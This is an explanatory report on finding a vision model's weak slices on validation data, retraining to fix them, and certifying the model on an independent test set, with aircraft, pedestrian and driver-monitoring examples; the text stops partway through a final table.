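# Finding a model's weak cases on validation data and certifying it on an independent test set

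## The data sets, the people who hold them and what a certificate claims

An aircraft detector is a machine-learning model that marks other aircraft in camera images so that the pilot or autopilot can avoid them. To build one, the developer collects images, labels the aircraft in them, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output agrees with the labels. The detector can work well overall and still miss aircraft in an unusual pose (position and orientation relative to the camera), such as a steeply banked aircraft with its belly toward the camera. Engineers use the term "corner case" for a rare input on which a model is likely to fail.

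Developers find corner cases by studying a model's errors on images kept out of training, then collect more images like the failures and retrain. Safety engineers accept this as a way to improve a model, but they want the evidence for its safety to come from images the developer has never seen, because images that guided a repair are a poor test of it. Repair and certification therefore need separate data sets, ideally held by different people, and much of the disagreement in the field is about how strict the separation has to be.

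Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) describe a real counterpart to the example in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, an aircraft detector they built at the aviation company Xwing. They trained it on 724 labelled images from test flights and tested it on 379 others. When they sorted images into four distance bands, up to 1,500 metres, the detector did better on near aircraft than on far ones. They checked no other property this way. They discuss a weakness at certain approach angles as a hypothetical case and say that a detector with that flaw "would need additional training before certification". They built the detector to try out a procedure and did not intend to certify it.

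### From fitting to certification

The developer first fits the model's parameters to the examples in the training set. A large model can memorise these examples, so good performance on them is little evidence of how it will perform on new images.

The validation set consists of examples that the developer keeps out of fitting and uses repeatedly to compare candidate models and choose hyperparameters, the settings that fitting does not determine, such as the size of the network. The developer can also diagnose weaknesses by dividing the set into slices, subsets that share a property, and may find that the model does far worse on the slice of steeply banked aircraft than on the rest. The developer may then change anything from the hyperparameters to the plan for the next flights.

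Developers keep the changes that raise the validation score, and some of those changes raised it by luck. If 100 detectors each missed 10% of aircraft in the long run and were all tested on the same 379 aircraft, the luckiest would appear to miss only about 6%, assuming their errors were unrelated. Real candidates resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, a gap between measured and true performance that arises when earlier results on a data set guide later choices tested on the same set.

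Before releasing a model, the developer runs it on an internal test set, which was not used for fitting or tuning, to get a less optimistic estimate of its performance. The released model then goes to the certifier, which is either the regulator or an independent body acting for the regulator or a buyer. The certifier runs the model on the certification set, which the developer has not seen, and decides whether the evidence is enough to certify it.

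| Data set | Who may look | How often | What a look may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | The developer | Without limit | The parameters |
| Validation set | The developer | After every training run | Hyperparameters, network design, labels, the next round of data collection |
| Internal test set | The developer, after tuning | Once per candidate model | Which candidate to release, or whether to go back to data collection |
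| Certification set | The certifier or a separate test team | Once per released model | The decision on the certificate |

### Why the developer's last test is not the certifier's test

The internal test set and the certification set both hold examples that played no part in fitting, but they serve different purposes. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them most clearly. It presents a University of York method for building a documented argument that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS requires three data sets. Development data covers both the training set and the validation set. The development team keeps the internal test data and uses it to judge its own candidate models. Verification data, the AMLAS term for the certification set, is used to test the model only after the team has declared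 the model fit for release.

In AMLAS the internal test is part of a loop. The team may repeatedly create and test models in search of the best one, and if none passes, it returns to data collection or even to the requirements. In one worked example, the team examines the misclassified test images, notices that bright sunlight causes many of the failures, and collects more sunlit images. This is sensible engineering, but it is in tension with a footnote in the same guidance, which warns that letting the development process view internal test data counts as leakage. An internal test set used this way becomes more like a second validation set. It can still support a decision to release, but as final evidence it has a milder form of the validation set's weakness.

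The two sets also differ in who gathers them and with what aim. Internal test images usually come from the developer's own flights and labelling staff, so they miss whatever those flights and staff missed. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to be gathered by people looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and withheld from the developers so that repairs address whole classes of failure. They do not insist on an outside party, but say independence should increase with the model's criticality, from gathering data at different sites to using separate teams or organisations. Gariel and colleagues would prefer an independent party to collect the certification set. At a minimum, they require separate flights and a way to verify that none of the set's images were used in training.

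### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, validation is part of building the model, while in safety engineering and product regulation it means checking that the finished system meets its purpose. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted guidance on medical devices that use AI, it acknowledged that the AI community applies the word to data curation and model tuning, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FDA itself uses the word to mean confirming that a product can consistently meet the requirements for its intended use, according to a summary by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) from IMDRF, an international forum of medical-device regulators, puts "Model Building and Tuning" in one step and "Verification and Validation" in the next.

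AMLAS uses "validation" in both senses. Its development data includes validation data in the machine-learning sense, but it also uses "validate" to mean checking that the safety requirements and data sets are fit for purpose. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021)使用 the clearer terms "analysis" and "testing". Analysis means looking for weak points and feeding them back into construction, while testing provides quantitative evidence that the model meets its requirements. In those terms, a validation set belongs to analysis, and a high score on it does not validate the model in the FDA's sense.

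### Measuring a detector

A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. To decide whether a box counts as a hit, testers divide the area it shares with the labelled box by the total area the two cover. This ratio is called the intersection over union, and testers commonly require it to be at least 0.5. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of aircraft without a matching box. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits.

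A lower confidence threshold produces more boxes, which reduces misses and usually adds false alarms. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. To calculate its simplest form, the tester ranks all boxes by confidence, adds up the precision at each hit and divides by the number of aircraft present. Suppose four aircraft are present and the detector reports five boxes, which in ranked order are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. The precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed aircraft adds nothing, so the average precision is 2.75/4, or about 69%. For a model that detects several classes of object, mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for each class.

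Gariel and colleagues' detector reached an average precision of 79%. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds, but a detector in flight runs at a single threshold, which affects how many aircraft it misses. The 79% therefore does not mean that the detector missed 21% of aircraft. An overall figure also does not show whether a detector is weak on a particular pose. Suppose a test has 1,000 aircraft, 50 of them banking steeply, and the detector misses 19 of the 950 ordinary ones and 25 of the banked ones. Its overall miss rate is 4.4%, which could meet a requirement of 5%, even though it misses half of the banked aircraft. Gariel and colleagues therefore want maximum error rates for specific situations as well as overall ones, and would tolerate weaker performance only where it is rare and less dangerous.

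### The operational domain and the sampling assumption

A miss rate describes a particular population of images, and a certifier needs that population to represent the operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Gariel and colleagues would define the detector's domain by location, weather, time of day, traffic, the attributes of other aircraft and the camera's characteristics, and they ask the applicant to list both the conditions and their expected proportions. Jöckel and colleagues call much the same thing the target application scope and relate it to the car industry's "operational design domain".

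Extending results from the test images to this domain relies on the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), a paper on hidden test sets for language models, describes this assumption as standard in machine learning. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same source with the same probabilities, here the images that the operational domain would produce. "Independent" means that drawing one example does not change the chances of drawing any other.

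Given such a sample, and a model chosen without reference to it, the measured error rate is an unbiased estimate of the true one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, derives the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. For n examples, the measured and true rates differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), except with probability δ. With 379 examples and δ of 5%, the margin is 7 percentage points. For k models, ln(2k/δ) replaces ln(2/δ), so the margin for a hundred models is only about 10.5 points. All hundred must be fixed before anyone sees a result. The guarantee no longer holds for a model that its developer adjusted in response to earlier test scores, because that model is not independent of the test data.

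The examples can also easily fail to be independent. Successive frames of one encounter show the same aircraft against the same sky, so 379 frames from a few encounters carry far less information than 379 encounters would. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Its model, which assigns images of manuscript pages to a class of script, scored 97% on new pages from manuscripts in its training set, 54% on manuscripts outside the training set, and 39% on the official test set, which also contains only unseen manuscripts. On patches with no writing, a model trained on other pages of the same manuscript gave the right class in 73% of cases, compared with 25% for a model that was not. The first model had evidently learned to recognise manuscripts as well as scripts. A detector can learn the sky and camera of a particular flight in the same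 way, so splitting the data by flight gives a better test than splitting the images at random.

A developer can satisfy the requirement of identical distribution by shuffling the data, but shuffling can hide how a model handles people unlike those it was trained on. In a well-known collection of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Census Bureau employees wrote the training examples and high school students wrote the test examples. Hardt and Recht recount that the makers of MNIST, the benchmark derived from this collection, mixed the two groups before splitting them again. This made the training and test distributions match, but it also meant that the benchmark could not be used to measure how well a model trained on the employees' handwriting reads the students', which a certifier would want to know.

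### What a certificate claims

In conventional aviation software, every line of code answers to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour lies in its parameters, which can't be matched to requirements in this way, so the case for certifying it rests heavily on test results. Gariel and colleagues state the goal: "Acceptable performance on the certification dataset implies performance in the operational domain." This inference holds only if the dataset covers the whole domain, including edge cases, and its images are independent of those used in development. It also applies only to one fixed model. Gariel and colleagues exclude systems that keep learning in flight, because every update would create an untested model, and they want the measurements repeated if engineers compress the network to fit the aircraft's hardware.

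The claim is probabilistic. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of requiring 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%. If the model makes no errors, 135 independent examples are enough to show this, since a model with 95% accuracy would get all 135 right less than once in a thousand attempts. Showing an accuracy of 99.9% with the same confidence takes 6,905 examples without an error.

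These numbers apply to each slice covered by a claim in the certificate. If one aircraft in twenty banks steeply, a sample that mirrors real traffic needs about 2,700 aircraft to contain 135 banked ones. This helps explain why the sources differ. Gariel and colleagues want data in roughly the proportions of real conditions, and Jöckel and colleagues want a representative sample, whereas under AMLAS the verification data should concentrate on difficult conditions. A set full of hard cases tests the weak slices properly, but its overall miss rate is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary traffic. A certifier can test the weak slices and still estimate the ordinary miss rate by measuring each slice separately and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs, provided that somebody knows those frequencies.

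### The early history of held-out data

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers. After they found that Woody Bledsoe's recognition method did badly on these characters, Bledsoe asked for the data and ran his own experiment, training on 40 writers and testing on the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first use of a train-test split. Bledsoe's error rate was about 60%, which he blamed on the shortage of data. Because he split the data by writer, his test measured performance on the handwriting of people who were not in the training data.

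A test set from ten writers is small. Cross-validation gets more out of scarce data. The developer divides the data into several parts, fits a model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, repeats this for every part, and averages the results. Every example is used for both fitting and testing, so no data remains that the developer has not used. Cross-validation also does not prevent what the textbook authors Richard Duda and Peter Hart called "training on the testing data" in 1973, the long refinement of a classifier against the same test results. They observed that this often goes unnoticed until new samples arrive.

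Distrust among funders was one reason for giving the test to a neutral body. In the mid-1980s the US defence research agency DARPA was wary of AI projects that promised more than they delivered, so its programme manager Charles Wayne had NIST create shared data sets for speech recognition and graded the programme by results on them. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour. For DARPA's work on machine translation, NIST kept the test data from the competing teams and scored their entries itself. Face recognition also had independent tests. In *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, Phillips, Grother and Micheals count three under the name FERET and two vendor tests. Phillips and colleagues later wrote that the 2002 vendor test became a basis for those of 2006 and 2010. The competition company Kaggle keeps two hidden sets. It uses one to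 rank entrants on a public leaderboard during the contest, and the other only at the end, to decide who wins.

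## The case for letting validation failures drive retraining

Developers have two reasons to use a model's validation errors to guide retraining. A model with an excellent average score can still fail on a rare kind of input, and engineers who can describe a failure know what data to collect next. Otherwise they have to collect more of everything, which is slow when the cases where the model fails are rare. If developers avoided looking at the errors to keep the validation images untouched, they would build the next model with flaws they could have found.

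### What an average leaves out

A pedestrian detector's average score can hide how often it misses people who are partly hidden. Researchers usually compare detectors on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a collection of street images. This subset contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) lists ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022. Their miss rates on this subset, averaged over nine false-alarm rates, range from 8.7% to 11.0%. For people less than 65% visible, the published rates range from 32.6% to 53.3%.

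The subset can also leave out the pedestrians in most danger. In one image from Feifel and colleagues, the benchmark ignores a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle. They prefer to group pedestrians by danger, starting from the distance a car needs for an emergency stop. At 30 km/h they allow 12 metres for braking, 4 for the system's processing time, 4 from the rear axle to the front of the car and 2 as a margin, for a total of 22 metres. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in these images. Feifel and colleagues count clearly visible people of at least that height as foreground and report the misses among them separately.

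Rare conditions cause the same problem. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes work with the car supplier IEE on a detector that estimates where a driver is looking. Few of the simulated test images show a head turned fully to one side, where one eye is barely visible. The detector can therefore be very accurate on average and still be unsafe whenever the driver's head is turned this way.

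### Kinds of corner case

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels by how hard they should be, in theory, for software to recognise.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself | Glare from a low sun, dirt on the windscreen |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | Heavy snow, or traffic on the other side of the road |
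| Object | A single unfamiliar object | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Familiar objects in an odd place or number | A fallen tree on the road, a demonstration |
| Scenario | A course of events over several frames | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

The levels matter to a developer because each requires different data. For example, a validation set of single images cannot reveal a failure that depends on a sequence of events.

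A steeply banked aircraft is a familiar object in an unfamiliar pose, which has no obvious place in the table. It fits better under the definition of a corner case that *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses for road scenes. There, an object is a corner case if it blocks or is about to block the vehicle's path, and if it either belongs to an uncommon class or is an unusual instance of a common one. The largest source, a million scenes from Chinese cities, yielded 1,057 scenes worth keeping. On the finished collection, standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall (the share of objects found) of at most 12.8%. More than 90% of the collection's objects belong to classes outside the usual list, so this figure reflects failures on new kinds of object more than failures on unusual views of familiar ones.

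### Recording attributes and scoring slices

The retraining loop has seven steps. The developer records attributes of each image, scores the model on each slice, tests whether a gap is real, looks for its cause, collects or synthesises data, retrains, and checks that the model has kept its old abilities.

The process starts with attributes because a developer can only slice the data by recorded properties. Gariel and colleagues record the other aircraft's callsign, from which they can look up its type, along with its distance, the time of day, and their own aircraft's position and orientation. They can calculate the sun's position relative to the camera from the time and their aircraft's position and orientation. Staff can add the weather and background by hand. The list does not include the other aircraft's bank angle, so an engineer who suspected a weakness there would need another label.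 The team also keeps a version history of its data and code and makes training exactly repeatable, so it is easier to trace a change in the score to a change in the data.

The developer scores the slices on validation images because the few mistakes a deep network makes on its training data carry little information about new images, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes.

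Suppose the validation set holds 10,000 images with one aircraft in each, and the detector misses 200 of them (2%). Staff have labelled the bank angle, and 60 images show a steeply banked aircraft. The detector misses 18 of those (30%) and 182 of the other 9,940 (1.8%).

Sixty images give only a rough estimate. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for proportions from small samples, puts the limits of the confidence interval at

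(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n the number of images and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 20% to 43%. The formula assumes independent images, so the true uncertainty is larger if the 60 come from a handful of encounters. Even the lower limit is ten times the overall miss rate.

### Telling a weak slice from an unlucky one

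If the detector's true miss rate on banked aircraft were 2%, it would miss 1.2 of the 60 on average, and the chance of 18 or more misses would be about 1 in 10 quadrillion. A gap that large needs no further proof, but smaller gaps do, especially when the developer has searched many slices to find them.

Suppose the developer checks 200 slices of 60 images each, and the true miss rate is 2% in every one. Under the binomial distribution, each slice has a 0.7% chance of five or more misses. About 1.4 of the 200 slices will therefore reach five misses by chance, and if the slices do not overlap, there is about a 75% chance of at least one. Such a slice would have a measured miss rate of at least 8.3%, about four times the true rate, and a manager might pay for a new series of flights to fix it. The repair would seem to work because the detector had no weakness there, so the slice's miss rate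 on new images would return to about 2% whatever the developer had done.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted probability of a false alarm by the number of slices tested. To keep the overall risk at 5% across the 200 slices, each slice can have only a 0.025% chance of a false alarm, so here it needs at least seven misses to be flagged. The banked aircraft easily meet that threshold. But a slice with a true miss rate of 10%, five times the average, would reach seven misses only 39% of the time, so the correction can overlook real weaknesses. Developers who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags.

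Retesting a suspicious slice on new images helps more. If a developer picks one slice and gathers 60 new images of it, they are testing a single hypothesis, so four misses are enough for significance at the 5% level. A slice with a true miss rate of 10% would show at least four misses 86% of the time. The first search can therefore flag slices on weaker evidence, because the retest removes most of those that looked bad only by chance.

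### From a weak slice to its cause

A weak slice can have several causes, and more training data does not fix all of them. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) surveyed published examples and found three common causes. The slice may be rare in the training data, its labels may contain more errors than labels elsewhere, or the model may have learned to rely on something that usually accompanies the target. For example, models for detecting collapsed lungs can respond to the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and then fail on patients who do not have one yet.

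All three could explain the missed aircraft. The training set may have few images of steeply banked aircraft, in which case the developer needs more of them. Or most level aircraft in the training images may appear against the sky and most banked ones against fields, and the detector has learned to depend on the sky. An engineer can check this by comparing level and banked aircraft against each background. If the detector also misses level aircraft over fields but finds banked ones against the sky, adding images from flights over farmland will help more than adding images of steep turns.

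Some apparent failures may also come from labelling errors. Gariel and colleagues place their first boxes automatically, using radar and the position reports that other aircraft broadcast, and they note that these reports are not always accurate. If a label is misplaced, a correct detection can be counted as a miss because the detector's box doesn't overlap the labelled one enough. In that case the developer should correct the labels before spending money on flights.

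Fahmy and colleagues found a cause besides these three. Their gaze detector had classes for eight directions but none for straight ahead, so it misclassified eyes looking at the centre. Retraining could not have fixed this until engineers added a ninth class.

### Collecting data, retraining and checking for losses

Steeply banked aircraft make up 0.6% of the images in the example. To obtain 600 more through ordinary flying, the developer would have to collect and label about 100,000 images. Having a second aircraft fly steep turns in front of the camera is much cheaper, but the developer can only plan such flights after finding the weakness.

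Simulation takes even less work. According to Fahmy and colleagues, IEE could generate hundreds of images in a few hours, with labels taken directly from the simulator's settings. An aircraft developer could likewise render a model aircraft at every combination of bank angle and viewing direction, and map where the detector fails without waiting for those situations to occur in flight. Fahmy and colleagues add that simulators do not reproduce reality perfectly, so the team still has to test on real images.

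The developer then retrains the model on the old and new images together. Fahmy and colleagues keep the original training set because training on the new images alone could make the model worse at what it already does well.

Successful retraining will barely change the overall score. If it cut the miss rate for banked aircraft from 30% to 2%, the detector would miss about 183 aircraft in the 10,000 images, compared with 200 before. The overall miss rate would fall by 0.17 percentage points, which is less than its margin of error of 0.27 points. A developer who judged changes only by the overall miss rate could easily reject this one.

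The average can also hide losses. Suppose the retrained detector misses only 3 of the 60 banked aircraft but 197 of the others, up from 182, so the total is still 200. To judge whether the 15 extra misses are a real loss, the developer compares the two models image by image. If the new model misses 15 ordinary aircraft that the old one found and finds none that the old one missed, retraining has almost certainly made it worse on ordinary aircraft. If it misses 115 that the old one found and finds 100 that the old one missed, the difference could easily be chance.

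### Finding weak slices when nobody recorded the attribute

Nobody can record every attribute in advance, so slice discovery methods try to find groups of similar errors. Most start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to images so that similar images get similar numbers. *HiBug2* (2025) divides these methods into two families. Slice-then-tag methods cluster the failures first and leave a person or a captioning model to describe each cluster, but the clusters often have no clear common theme. The other family first generates attributes for each image and then looks for combinations of attributes with many errors.

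Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, belongs to the first family. It embeds images using a network trained on both images and text, which places a picture close to phrases that describe it. A statistical model then groups the images using their embeddings, their true labels and the predictions of the model being tested, so that images in a group tend to look similar and fail in the same way. Finally, Domino finds a phrase close to each group and gives it as a suggested name.

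To measure how often such methods succeed, the team constructed 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak slice. Some slices were rare, at 1% to 10% of their class, while others had a misleading correlation or faulty labels. Domino, the best method of 2022, identified the weak slice in only 36% of the cases, and earlier methods did so in at most 23%. Domino also produced the slice's exact name in 35% of cases.

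Detectors add another difficulty, because one image can contain several objects and the detector may fail on only one. *VISLIX* (2025) addresses this by combining the embedding of each false alarm or missed object with that of a larger window around it. In one example, a false alarm on three barrels is easier to understand when the larger window shows that they are in a motorcycle's sidecar.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Apple, starts by using a language model to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". Descriptions of sample image regions suggest more. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it meets a condition. The method keeps the condition as a weak slice if errors become more frequent as the score rises. The basic version looks for the steepest rise within any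 window of neighbouring scores. A window may hold as few as five objects, so a chance run of errors could produce a steep slope. The team therefore also tried a rank correlation with a significance test. This version did about as well, and its results held up under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

For the evaluation, Zhang and colleagues had researchers define 21 weak slices in detectors' errors, and annotators then assigned errors to them. On average, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for a slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. The test was easier than real use because the team had first removed every error outside the defined slices, while real validation data also contains many errors that follow no pattern.

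GH-ESD produced 102 slices and HiBug2 produced 3,666, most of them combinations of three attributes. Searching a list that long again risks flagging slices that look weak only by chance. If the model were not actually weak on any of the 3,666 slices, and each held 60 images with a true miss rate of 2%, about 26 would still show five or more misses.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the detector on one of the discovered slices, bicycles partly hidden by a person. They searched the existing training images for similar cases and gave these more weight during further training. The detector's mean average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, while further training on all the bicycle images without special weights raised it only to 28.6%. So a developer may be able to repair a weakness without collecting new data, if the training set already contains enough relevant examples. The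 scores cover bicycles in general, so they don't show how much the detector improved on the partly hidden ones.

### HUDD: clustering by what the network responded to

A network may misclassify two similar-looking images for different reasons, so HUDD, the method of Fahmy and colleagues, groups failures by the parts of the network that produced the wrong answer. For each misclassified image, it works backwards from the output to calculate how much each neuron contributed, producing a heatmap for each layer. For each layer, it then measures the distance between every pair of images' heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It keeps the clusters from the layer where they are most compact.

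Engineers can then look at a few images from each cluster to see what those images share. At five images per cluster, they would inspect between 1.5% and 23% of the errors, depending on the network. Because the images came from simulators, the team could compare the clusters with the simulators' settings. In the head-pose network, 15 of 17 clusters matched a condition the team had marked in advance as likely to cause errors, such as a head turned as far as it would go. The other two contained faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images.

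HUDD uses the same clusters for retraining. Engineers gather a large pool of unlabelled images, and HUDD selects those whose heatmaps are closest to those of the known failures, so only the selected images need labels. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of failure also influence training, and adds the balanced set to the original training set.

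Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two simpler procedures that labelled the same number of images but chose them at random from the pool. One retrained on all the chosen images, and the other only on those the network got wrong. The team ran each procedure ten times on six networks.

| Task | Accuracy before retraining | After HUDD | After the better random procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
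| Open or closed eyes | 88.0% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| Head pose | 44.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Facial landmarks | 45.0% | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

HUDD beat random selection on all six tasks by between 0.3 and 2.1 points, but most of the improvement came from adding new images of any kind. The head-pose network gained 24 points with HUDD and almost 23 with random selection. It had been trained on six simulated faces and performed poorly on a seventh. The new images introduced two more faces, which probably helped however the team selected the images.

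The gaze network's results are the best argument for targeting. The network was already 96% accurate, and HUDD made it slightly better, while both random procedures made it slightly worse. A developer whose model already does well on average is in much the same position.

HUDD also had an advantage in this comparison. The team selected new images that resembled failures from a test set, then measured the improvement on that same set, which makes it a validation set in this report's terms. The results show that HUDD can repair the failures it finds, but they are weaker evidence that the repair extends to unseen cases.

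### Whether people can act on a discovered slice

A cluster of failures is useful only if somebody can say what its members have in common, since a flight crew cannot act on a list of image numbers. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can identify these common features correctly. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five classes, including airplanes. They prepared 60 groups of photographs in which the model often failed to find the object. Domino produced 20 of the groups, a similar method called PlaneSpot produced another 20, and the last 20 were random samples of the model's errors.

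Fifteen computer science students looked at 12 groups each and described where they thought the model was weak. The team gathered photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the class as a whole. They found enough matching photographs to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions.

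Students who had seen Domino's groups were right 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helps, but an engineer who trusted it without checking would still aim about one in four data collection efforts at a weakness that does not exist or is smaller than it seems.

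Descriptions that seemed to fit their group well were no more reliable. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display, 60% were correct, about the same as for Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods look for errors, so they may pick out the few airplanes over water that the model missed and leave out the many it found. The viewer would then see a consistent set of failures and wrongly conclude that water is the problem.

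People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30% of these groups, all three descriptions differed. Specialists with better tools might do better than these students, who saw only 20 photographs per group. Several students asked to see more photographs to check their ideas. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should retrieve examples that contradict a user's explanation, such as airplanes over water that the model did find.

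### Why the validation set needs new images

A validation set becomes less reliable for guiding retraining after several rounds of use. In the first round, the developer collects images that resemble the 18 missed aircraft and keeps the retrained model partly because it now finds them. This fits the repair to the 60 banked aircraft in the validation set, so they no longer represent banked aircraft in general. Choosing the best of many models by the same score adds further bias. The score may keep rising while the model's performance in flight stays the same, and the developer may stop looking for weaknesses too early.

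A developer who keeps reusing old images will also eventually stop finding new failures. Zhang and colleagues point out that the errors a developer can discover depend on what the evaluation data contains. They had too few examples to confirm or rule out one suspected weakness of their detectors, on cars largely hidden by trees. A pose that occurs once in 20,000 images will be absent from a set of 10,000 about 61% of the time, and then no analysis of that set can reveal it. A new sample gives the developer another chance to find it.

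Gariel and colleagues expect data collection to continue throughout development. When they find a weakness, they expect to add new data to both the training and test sets, and they may remove images from cameras no longer in use. They keep the certification set separate from this process.

Replacing the images of a repaired slice takes more data than finding the weakness did. If the retrained detector misses 2 of 60 new banked aircraft, Wilson's formula gives a range from about 1% to 11%, which is too wide to show that the problem is solved. With 20 misses in 600 new images, the measured rate is the same, but the range narrows to 2% to 5%. The old images remain useful for training and for checking that past failures have not returned.

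Scores from the old and new validation sets are not directly comparable, because one set may be harder. A developer who changes sets therefore has to run the previous model on the new images as well.

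## The case for certifying only on data the developer has never seen

Even if a developer replaces the validation images after each repair, the new images cannot serve as final evidence. The engineers who repair the model also plan the new flights, so the images reflect what the engineers already suspect, and the model's scores on them will guide the next changes. Safety engineers therefore want the certifier to test on images from outside this process. Their argument has several premises, and each calls for a different precaution.

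### What each premise requires

A certificate is a claim about how a model will perform on future images, but the certifier can judge the model only on a sample. By itself, this requires only that the sample represent the operational domain, and the developer could supply such a sample.

A measured miss rate is an unbiased estimate only if nobody used the sample to choose the model. The developer therefore must not see the test images or any scores on them, since scores alone are enough to choose one model over another.

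A secret test set can still be too similar to the training data. If the certifier withheld every tenth frame of the developer's own training flights, a detector could do well on those frames because it had learned the skies, cameras and individual aircraft of those flights. The test images therefore have to come at least from other flights. It also helps if different people collect them, because a team that never thinks of flying toward a low sun will omit that condition from both the training and test images.

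The reason to have an outside laboratory hold the test set is that a certifier cannot see whether engineers have opened a file on their own company's servers. Engineers need not be dishonest to have done so, since labelled data is expensive and a team short of it will be tempted to get more use out of the test set. With an outside laboratory, the certifier does not have to take the company's word. The laboratory adds nothing statistically, because a company that kept the set from its engineers would measure the same miss rate. Substitutes, such as a separate internal team or access records, have a better chance of working for this precaution than for any other.

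### How test information reaches a model

Engineers at the car supplier Bosch describe nine safety concerns about neural networks in automated driving in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020). The seventh, SC-7, is inadequate separation of test and training data. They point to consecutive video frames, repeated recordings at the same places, and developers who optimise on the test set as causes.

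Exact copies are the easiest problem to find. Gariel and colleagues track every item in their aircraft data by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A certifier could compare two lists of hashes without either side handing over its images. But resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash, so the comparison misses near-duplicates. Test teams can create near-duplicates by accident. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, works through the example of a stop-sign detector and proposes altering existing images where real ones of difficult conditions are unavailable. If a test team added artificial fog to images the developer had trained on, the detector might still recognise the scenes from training.

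Neighbouring frames have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a detector misses 2% of aircraft in frames that lie next to training frames and 10% in encounters it has never seen. If 60% of the test frames are neighbours of training frames, the measured miss rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, about half the 10% that matters in service. Collecting more frames in the same way would narrow the margin of error around 5.2% without bringing the estimate closer to 10%.

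Shared locations are harder to notice, because the images can come from different days and look different. Two flights from the same airfield pass over the same fields, and a detector may have learned where aircraft usually appear against that landscape. Willers and colleagues suggest recording test data on different days and at different locations from the training data, and having someone review the split afterwards. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, assigns each city to only one of its sets. Aircraft data should also be checked for shared aircraft, because the test team may hire the same light aircraft that the developer hired to fly in front of the camera, and both sets would then contain the same paintwork.

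Choosing among models by their test scores uses information from the test set, even if no test image enters the training data. According to Willers and colleagues, developers tend to continue training until the network meets its goals on the test set. Each decision to continue or stop also uses information from that set.

Engineers can also be influenced by what they remember from the test data. Someone who has seen the detector miss a banked aircraft over a lake may order more flights over lakes, or choose a network design that copes better with reflections. Searching the training files will not reveal this influence. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set can never be a true test set again once information from it has reached the modeller. It recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after use.

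| Route | Does secrecy stop it? | Does separate collection stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and near-duplicates | No, both sides may draw on the same source | Yes |
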